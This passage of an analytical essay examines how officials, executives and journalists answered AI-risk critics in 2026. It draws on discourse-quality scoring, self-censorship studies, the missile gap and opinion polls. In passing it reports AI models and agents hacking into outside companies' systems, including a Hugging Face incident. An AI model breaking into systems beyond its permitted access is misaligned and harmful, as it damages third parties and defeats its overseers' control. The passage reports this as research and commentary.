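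Suppose one coder chooses the main code for all eight statements, and another chooses the alternative for Trump's remark in Ireland, for Sacks and for Vance. They agree on five of the eight, or 62.5 per cent. Given how often each coder used each category, they would agree on about 17 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.625 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or about 0.55, which researchers usually call moderate.

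The disagreement would change a study's conclusions, because the first coder finds two instances of "act alone" and no motive attacks, while the second finds one motive attack and no instances of "act alone". Sacks's post contains both, so a better method would let coders give a statement more than one code.

Journalists disagreed about Vance's statement in a similar way. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) treated his position as essentially the same as Trump's. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă"*, saw a break with Trump because Vance was willing to consider that the danger might be real. Both readings are reasonable, since Vance took the risk more seriously than Trump did but offered no more government action.

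It is also unclear whom Trump was calling traitors. The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* took him to mean Amodei and others who had raised the alarm. That reading is plausible because Trump had just mocked Amodei by name, but his warning to leakers could equally have been about government staff. A coder can record a loyalty attack on critics in general without deciding whether Amodei was the target.

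### The employee, the executive and the campaigner

Coxon, Amodei and the campaigners behind the 2023 letter all wanted AI development to slow down, but they drew different responses. Coxon had no reputation outside his field, yet even Huang, who sees no scientific basis for the catastrophe Coxon fears, praised his courage. Experiments on people who argue against their own interests would partly predict this response, because Coxon gave up a job and unvested shares to speak. His inexperience also showed when, according to Antena 3, he admitted that concrete scenarios in which AI kills everyone were very hard to convey and that he needed to work on explaining them.

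Amodei had more influence and drew more hostility. His essay led a competitor to make public commitments within a day, which no campaigner had achieved, but the president mocked him and Sacks questioned his motives. His company was also preparing to sell shares, which gave people reason to ask whether the warning served its business. An employee who raises the same concerns inside a company may get no answer. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

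Campaigners had made similar warnings for years, and Amodei was among those who dismissed them. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "some of the least sensible voices" had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. He accused them of thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack on people who were more worried than Amodei. Eight months later, Amodei told CBS that the industry had lied to people about the risks for too long.

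The comparison has limits because the three statements differed somewhat in content and timing. The campaigners wanted a pause, which Amodei still opposes, and they asked for it before AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Better evidence and a milder proposal could explain much of his warmer reception in the industry. A fairer comparison would be with campaigners who asked for outside evaluators in September 2026, and would include whether Altman or Trump answered them.

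Tiền Phong notes that Nvidia profits directly from the expansion of AI, so Huang has as obvious an interest in speed as Amodei could have in regulation. Officials who questioned Amodei's motives did not publicly question Huang's, and the president telephoned him on stage. This difference in treatment fails Brian Martin's double standard test and suggests that Amodei's opponents objected to his conclusion more than to his financial interest.

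### When the charge of regulatory capture is sound

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors, which is now called regulatory capture. In a 2013 book, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test for capture. A researcher has to establish what would serve the public, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the change.

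AI rules could protect the leading companies by placing a heavier burden on smaller ones. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on outside evaluators, that would be 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does, reduces the problem. An agreement to slow down could also protect the leaders by preserving their lead over rivals. Amodei gives his opponents some support on this point by promising in his essay that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

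Congress had not passed a law requiring outside evaluators by September 2026, so critics of Amodei who warned of regulatory capture were predicting what such a law would do. Anthropic also committed to outside evaluators immediately, in the same essay that asked governments to require them of its competitors. A company looking only for an advantage would have had less reason to do this before a law required it. Musk, who runs a competing AI company, supported the general idea, though he would have had reason to object to a rule designed to keep Anthropic ahead.

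Trump and Sacks gave conflicting accounts of AI executives' interests. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks said they wanted regulation because it would protect them. A rule could do both by bankrupting weak companies and protecting strong ones, but neither man argued that any particular rule would.

Doubts about the companies' sincerity are easier to defend. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed in mid-September that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. By then there was some evidence of companies holding back to their own disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some evaluations over the summer while they added safeguards, and Altman said he would delay OpenAI's sale of shares until at least 2027. But a delayed share sale does not slow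 research, and OpenAI released a large set of new products on the day of the White House accord.

The argument that companies should act alone is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. Sacks was right that Anthropic needed nobody's permission to slow its own work. But an agreement between competitors to limit their progress could break competition law, and Amodei had said it would need government support. The July signatories had also pointed out that one company's restraint does little if the others continue.

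The accord that Sacks preferred also risks capture, because it lets the companies it is meant to restrain choose the standards and, apparently, the auditors. This does not raise costs for newcomers, so it is not capture in Stigler's sense, but it could easily serve the signatories better than the public. Concern about capture is a reason to examine both this accord and Amodei's proposed law, though doing so would not show whether AI is dangerous.

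### Critics who say extinction is a distraction

Some people reject the warnings without defending the race. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, criticised the pause letter within days of its publication. They argued that it focused on imagined future minds and ignored present harms, such as companies exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose how they build their systems and accept responsibility for the results.

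The White House accord gives this objection some support. Its list of dangers covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems, but its terms do not mention jobs, surveillance, discrimination or harm to children. If people worried about catastrophe use their influence to push for agreements like this one, workers and children may not benefit.

But the omission may have had more to do with Trump's dislike of regulation than with talk of extinction. The two sets of concerns also overlap more in 2026 than they did in 2023. The Hugging Face incident harmed a company and is one of Amodei's main reasons for expecting worse. Independent auditors with proper access could look for discrimination as well as deception. Vance's complaint about missing cyber defences is also about present harm, and the companies could act on it without settling the argument about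 extinction.

### Claims that China is behind the opposition

Trump's posts mixed several claims about China that need different evidence. The Chinese government would plausibly be glad to see Americans block data centres, but that does not explain why Americans block them. To show that Chinese propagandists encourage the opposition, investigators would have to trace accounts or payments to those propagandists. To show that China created the opposition, they would also need evidence that it began with those efforts rather than with residents worried about noise or electricity bills.

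Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign and hinted that the people behind it served foreign interests, but he offered no evidence for either claim. RedState's *Trump* (2026) went further, recalling the pandemic and asking whether AI critics were "being used for a similar propaganda effort". A question like this leaves readers with a suspicion that the writer never has to prove. Investigators might still find Chinese accounts spreading messages against data centres. But as with Reagan's 1982 claim about the nuclear freeze, interference would not prove that foreigners had created the movement.

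The suspicion is especially implausible in Amodei's case. He wants to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China, and he rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

### How China responded

In a post on 14 September, Trump claimed, without giving a source, that President Xi had just ruled out any Chinese obstacle to AI (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). The Straits Times reported that the Chinese government had rejected any suggestion of a slowdown. But that same day, Beijing updated its AI safety framework to reduce threats to its political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. The new safeguards were not meant to hold back companies such as DeepSeek.

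China's position in September therefore supported the American argument that a rival would keep going. But nobody had offered Beijing a joint agreement, so its position did not show that it would refuse one. That month the two governments took a smaller step, moving to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds the White House for this in his November essay.

Beijing's concern about misuse also suggests that Chinese leaders do not see AI safety as a purely Western worry. Some American officials oppose slowing AI development because they expect China to keep racing. They could ask Beijing what limits it would accept and how each side could check that the other was keeping to them.

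## Evidence on public debate: what is left unsaid, distorted or brought to light

The way officials and companies respond to a critic can affect people who never spoke out. Colleagues may keep quiet, campaigners may choose safer words, and voters may end up with a false idea of the danger or of the rival. An attack can also draw more attention to a warning. Testing any of this requires a way to judge how good a debate is.

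### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists often use the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation*. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people should settle disputes by exchanging reasons that everyone affected could accept. Coders divide a debate into speeches, pick out the parts that contain a demand (a proposal about what should or should not be done), and score those parts in seven categories.

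| Category | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of a particular group | 2: the common good |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
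| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: a compromise that fits the current agenda |

Two of the index's creators tested it on a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. Working separately, they picked out the same 56 speeches. Every speaker stuck to their position, so they had no attempts at compromise to score.

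The index gives some odd results for the answers that AI critics received in September 2026. Mike Johnson's objection that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States links a policy to a consequence, which scores 2 for justification. Amodei's essay gives several reasons and proposes steps that others could negotiate over, so it scores well on both justification and compromise. Trump's posts mention the warning but call it a hoax, which scores 1 for counterarguments, higher than the 0 for ignoring it. Google's bland reply to the employees' letter in July contains no demand, so coders would leave it out.

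Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences. An attack on a speaker's motives is a claim about sincerity, so the index can record the attack but cannot show whether it was fair. The index also doesn't check facts, so a speech with two complete reasons gets the top score for justification even if both rest on a false number.

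Researchers have no agreed cut-off between good and bad debate, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, and no standard way to combine the seven scores. For *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues had several language models score 100 transcripts of Israeli parliamentary committees. The models' scores agreed more closely when the categories came from real transcripts than when they came from theory. Automated scoring could make it practical to compare thousands of answers to AI critics, although models that agree may share the same mistake. Studies that have tried this for the argument about racing are hard to find.

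### Silence

Scoring speeches cannot measure what people decided not to say. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, looked for such self-censorship among American health researchers after a political attack. In July 2003 the Republican congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That autumn a congressional aide accidentally sent the NIH a much longer list of grants, which named 157 lead researchers. A conservative Christian lobby group later said it had written the list. The NIH defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

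Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed all 162 people involved, of whom 82 replied. Of those, 51 per cent had removed sensitive words, such as "gay" or "needle-exchange", from later grant applications. A further 7 per cent had reframed studies to make them less controversial, and 17 per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people said the affair had made them change jobs, move abroad or leave academic research. Only a third thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen, perhaps because the others expected careful wording to protect them.

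The low response rate could bias these figures in either direction. Some researchers were eager to talk, while three refused because they feared someone might subpoena the data. If none of the 80 people who did not reply had changed their wording, the true rate would be 26 per cent instead of 51. If all of them had, it would be 75 per cent. Kempner accepts that her study cannot prove cause, because people were recalling old decisions and she had no comparison group. Even at the lowest figure, about a quarter of these researchers changed how they described their work after an attack in which nobody lost a grant.

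In 2021, Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had talked to the media about Covid-19. About 22 per cent reported threats of physical or sexual violence and 15 per cent reported death threats, according to *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic*, an account from the journal's publisher. The scientists volunteered by answering an emailed invitation, so those with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* reports that 81 per cent experienced at least occasional personal attacks, and that the journal Science found lower rates in a later survey that was not limited to scientists who had spoken to the media.

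According to Times Higher Education, the scientists who reported the most attacks were the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again. But 85 per cent of the whole sample called their dealings with the media always or mostly positive, so many evidently kept speaking to journalists despite the abuse. The survey missed anyone who had avoided journalists from the start.

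Pressure can also come from colleagues. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey of American faculty in which 4 to 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. Between 6 and 36 per cent supported milder penalties, such as public condemnation or an investigation, for peers who made controversial claims.

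The evidence on AI employees is much thinner. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Of those, 42 per cent feared an industry blacklist and 40 per cent feared losing equity. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as one who hid a fear of catastrophe. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of the leading laboratories. The survey suggests that some people keep quiet for these reasons, but it does not reliably show how many.

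AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for whistleblower protection in AI, has worked with Coventry University to design a more careful survey on what stops staff at six leading AI companies from speaking up. It includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report. Citing an online post, AIWI also says OpenAI's old exit terms had required more than 500 former employees to stay silent about the company.

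Messages between employees show more directly what people were not saying in public. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon had taken the chat public. *How talk in AI companies is increasingly turning to doomsday* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes both messages and describes similar conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Some staff then began urging executives to pause. The messages show that employees held views they had not published, but they may have kept quiet out of loyalty, because of a confidentiality agreement, or because they believed they could do more good by staying inside.

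Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, recorded interviews with 22 current and former laboratory staff and had published 12 of them when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. Zvi writes that such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current ones from taking part, mainly through cultural pressure. The only person from Anthropic in the published interviews had left the company. But Palisade found people through its own contacts, so the absence of current Anthropic employees is only weak evidence of such pressure.

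Researchers' own accounts support the claim that political attacks lead to self-censorship. The same is likely in AI laboratories, and the three researchers OpenAI fired in October say it has happened. Nobody has measured how common it is there.

### Softer words and borrowed words

People who do speak may weaken what they say. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes. Sea level, for instance, rose about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the best estimate in the UN climate panel's 2001 report had been less than 2. Brysse and colleagues attributed this mainly to a scientific culture in which people value restraint and punish false alarms more than missed dangers.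 The models of the time also represented melting ice sheets poorly, which could be another explanation.

In 2015, Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues described another process, which they called seepage, in which scientists under pressure adopt their opponents' terms. Opponents of climate science had claimed for years that global warming had stopped. Scientists rejected that conclusion but began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" themselves, although they had never named similar fluctuations in the past. Lewandowsky and colleagues suspected that constant accusations of alarmism had led scientists to use these terms. Other climate researchers replied that warming really had slowed for some years and that the reasons were worth studying. Seepage is hard to prove, since scientists may also use an opponent's term because it describes something real.

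Some people who worry about AI now describe it as a matter of national security and competition with China. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety groups of using a supposed arms race to lower the standards for military AI. Engineers who work on nuclear plants or weapons define terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" precisely. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI safety groups have replaced these definitions with vaguer ones and left out the most important step, society's decision about how much risk to accept.

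Khlaaf and Myers West point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found risk analysis. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to an annual risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI within a decade equates to roughly 1 per cent a year, about 100 times Starr's limit. A critic who accepts Hubinger's figure could use Starr's standard to argue against AI without mentioning China. Khlaaf and Myers West would not make that argument, because they consider existential risk speculative.

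Safety groups had a practical reason to talk about China. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything" in Washington and get it done. But they may also have been sincere, since Amodei, for one, has long wanted both safety and an American lead. To show that safety groups reframed their arguments under pressure, a researcher would need to compare their public documents with private ones, or track how their wording changed as officials became more interested in the race.

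Describing AI as a contest also helps people who oppose safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". A safety group that had justified its own proposals as ways to beat China would have found it awkward to reject the idea that AI is a contest with China.

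Race framing may weaken critics in the rival country too. Sacks was in Shanghai when Washington released its 2025 AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan, which opens with a line about a race, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand, but the effect rarely comes up in American debates.

The employees who wrote the July 2026 letter may also have softened their language. They wrote "pace", a milder word than the "pause" of 2023, and this may have persuaded people to sign who would not have signed a demand to stop. But "pace" also accurately described what the employees wanted, so treating it as evidence of fear would be unfair.

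### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" is the best historical example of a race debate based on a false number.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American intelligence agencies could not count Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many the country could build. In August 1958 they jointly estimated that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. That same month, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers to expect 1,000 by 1961.

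| Source | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Alsop, August 1958 | 1,000 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, August 1958 | Perhaps 500 |
| Air Force intelligence, August 1960 | About 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | About 150 |
| Army and Navy intelligence, August 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Operational launchers, according to later research | 4 |

The 1958 joint estimate was more than 100 times too high. Even the Army and Navy, the most sceptical agencies, overestimated by a factor of about twelve.

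President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of large Soviet missile deployments. In January 1960 his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the latest estimates were lower because they now described what the Soviet Union would probably build rather than what it could build. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of manipulating intelligence to balance the budget, although its figures were much closer to the truth than his. Senator John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in that year's presidential campaign.

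After Kennedy won, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The White House denied that he had reached that conclusion. McNamara offered to resign, but Kennedy kept him. The Army and Navy analysts suffered no obvious penalty either, and their lower figures appeared in the official estimate as a dissent.

The error persisted because both governments kept secrets. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and foreigners could not inspect the factories. Eisenhower could not publish the U-2 photographs without admitting to illegal flights, which ended when the Soviet Union shot down a plane in May 1960. The flights had also covered too little of the country to rule out hidden bases, so analysts could still disagree in good faith. The first successful spy satellite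 returned its film in August 1960, and within about a year analysts had good enough pictures of most of the suspected sites to settle the question.

Some people who knew the secret estimates still preferred higher ones. CIA director Allen Dulles discussed the secret estimates with Symington in August 1958, but Symington trusted the larger numbers he had heard from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built America's Atlas missile. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest official figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had an interest in doubting those figures.

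Kennedy sped up missile production in 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. But the government settled on 1,000 after it knew that the supposed missile gap did not exist, partly because the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more. The debate was wrong about Soviet missiles, but it is unclear how many American missiles resulted from that mistake.

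This case also offers little evidence that silencing critics leads to bad policy, because the doubters included the president. Secrecy and the rewards for alarm did more damage. Many speeches about the gap would have scored well on the Discourse Quality Index, since the speakers gave reasons and appealed to the whole country's safety.

Claims about China's progress in AI are also difficult to check. Transformer points out that Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Spending is only a rough guide to capability because better algorithms can partly make up for lower spending, and satellite images cannot show how good a company's algorithms are.

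### Attention and the polls of autumn 2026

Attacks sometimes help the people they target. Brian Martin, who proposed the double standard test, argues that an attack backfires when people hear about it and consider it unfair. Kempner found some evidence of this. About 10 per cent of her respondents felt pride when they learned their names were on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some became more determined to finish their research, but even they censored themselves.

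AI became more important to voters while officials were attacking people who warned about it. In figures that Zvi quotes, David Shor found that its importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Resignations, hearings and the Hugging Face incident were also in the news at the time, so the attacks may have caused some of the rise or none of it.

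Support for slowing AI was already high before the loudest attacks. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set rules. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent supported the bill, including 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before hearing of him.

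Public First, a research company that shares its name with the American campaign network, polled people in six Western countries for Politico on 13-15 September. Respondents could choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it for major benefits. Between 45 and 51 per cent chose the pause, and between 31 and 40 per cent chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause by only 44 to 40 per cent. Almost half of them said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

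These two polls differ too much to show whether Trump's remarks on 13 and 14 September cut Republican support for a pause from 63 to 44 per cent. One poll described a bill, while the other asked people to give up major benefits. Republicans and Trump voters are also slightly different groups. To measure the effect of Trump's attacks, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question before and after them. Even then, Amodei's essay and other news from that weekend could have changed some answers. Randomised experiments on messages about China avoid this problem, but they did not test the president's posts.

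Survey respondents who choose a "pause" can also differ in what they want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. When a question offers only two options, some people who choose a pause may just want slower progress.

The public does not seem to have accepted the most common attack on critics' motives. Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people had often dismissed predictions of catastrophe as marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that the public considered the researchers' warnings genuine. In several of the countries Politico polled, a sizeable share of respondents would let their country fall behind if this made AI safer. Concern crossed party lines more in Europe and Canada than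 in the United States. The American partisan divide is modest in the Data for Progress figures, and the polls cannot show whether attacks on critics widened it.

### What experts disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. Arguments about greed and loyalty may therefore miss what separates the two sides.

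The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the danger from AI with gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Proving that either man had a financial interest would not settle those questions.

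Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (on average 5.9 versus 5.5). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully. But guests on a long podcast have time to explain themselves, so arguments in Congress or on X may look quite different.

Experts' familiarity with safety research may also affect how worried they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Critics can take this as a sign that their opponents have not studied the problem, but the survey cannot show whether knowledge led to concern or concern led people to read the research.

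### The case for harsh scrutiny

Some warnings are weak or self-serving, and polite audiences may not challenge them. Campaigners often cite surveys in which AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the average was 18 per cent. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, though that was still 1,489 people, according to Smartmania.

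Opponents suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that funding might have influenced the questions in an earlier AI Impacts survey, because some of the group's funders also supported campaigns about existential risk. This was partly an attack on the group's motives, but it also raised the testable question of whether researchers bring up extinction unprompted.

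RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed answers from nearly 4,000 researchers who described their concerns in their own words. Most did not mention an apocalypse, and even the most common concern, malicious use, came up in only 10.6 per cent of answers. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can consider fraud a more pressing problem and still put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent. But a campaigner who quotes only the extinction figure gives a misleading impression of what most researchers worry about.

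Insiders sometimes invite scrutiny of themselves and their companies. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He also thinks the companies exaggerate their need for a joint agreement, since any of them could stop alone. David Sacks made a similar point while accusing the executives of hypocrisy, but Irving's version is harder to dismiss as an excuse for building AI quickly.

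The missile gap was itself a warning that deserved tougher questions. Asking who gave Symington his numbers, and how a missile manufacturer could know them, would have cast doubt on his source's motives and brought the debate closer to the truth. Such cases make it plausible that harsh scrutiny can improve a debate, but nobody has measured how often it exposes bad warnings and how often it deters good ones.
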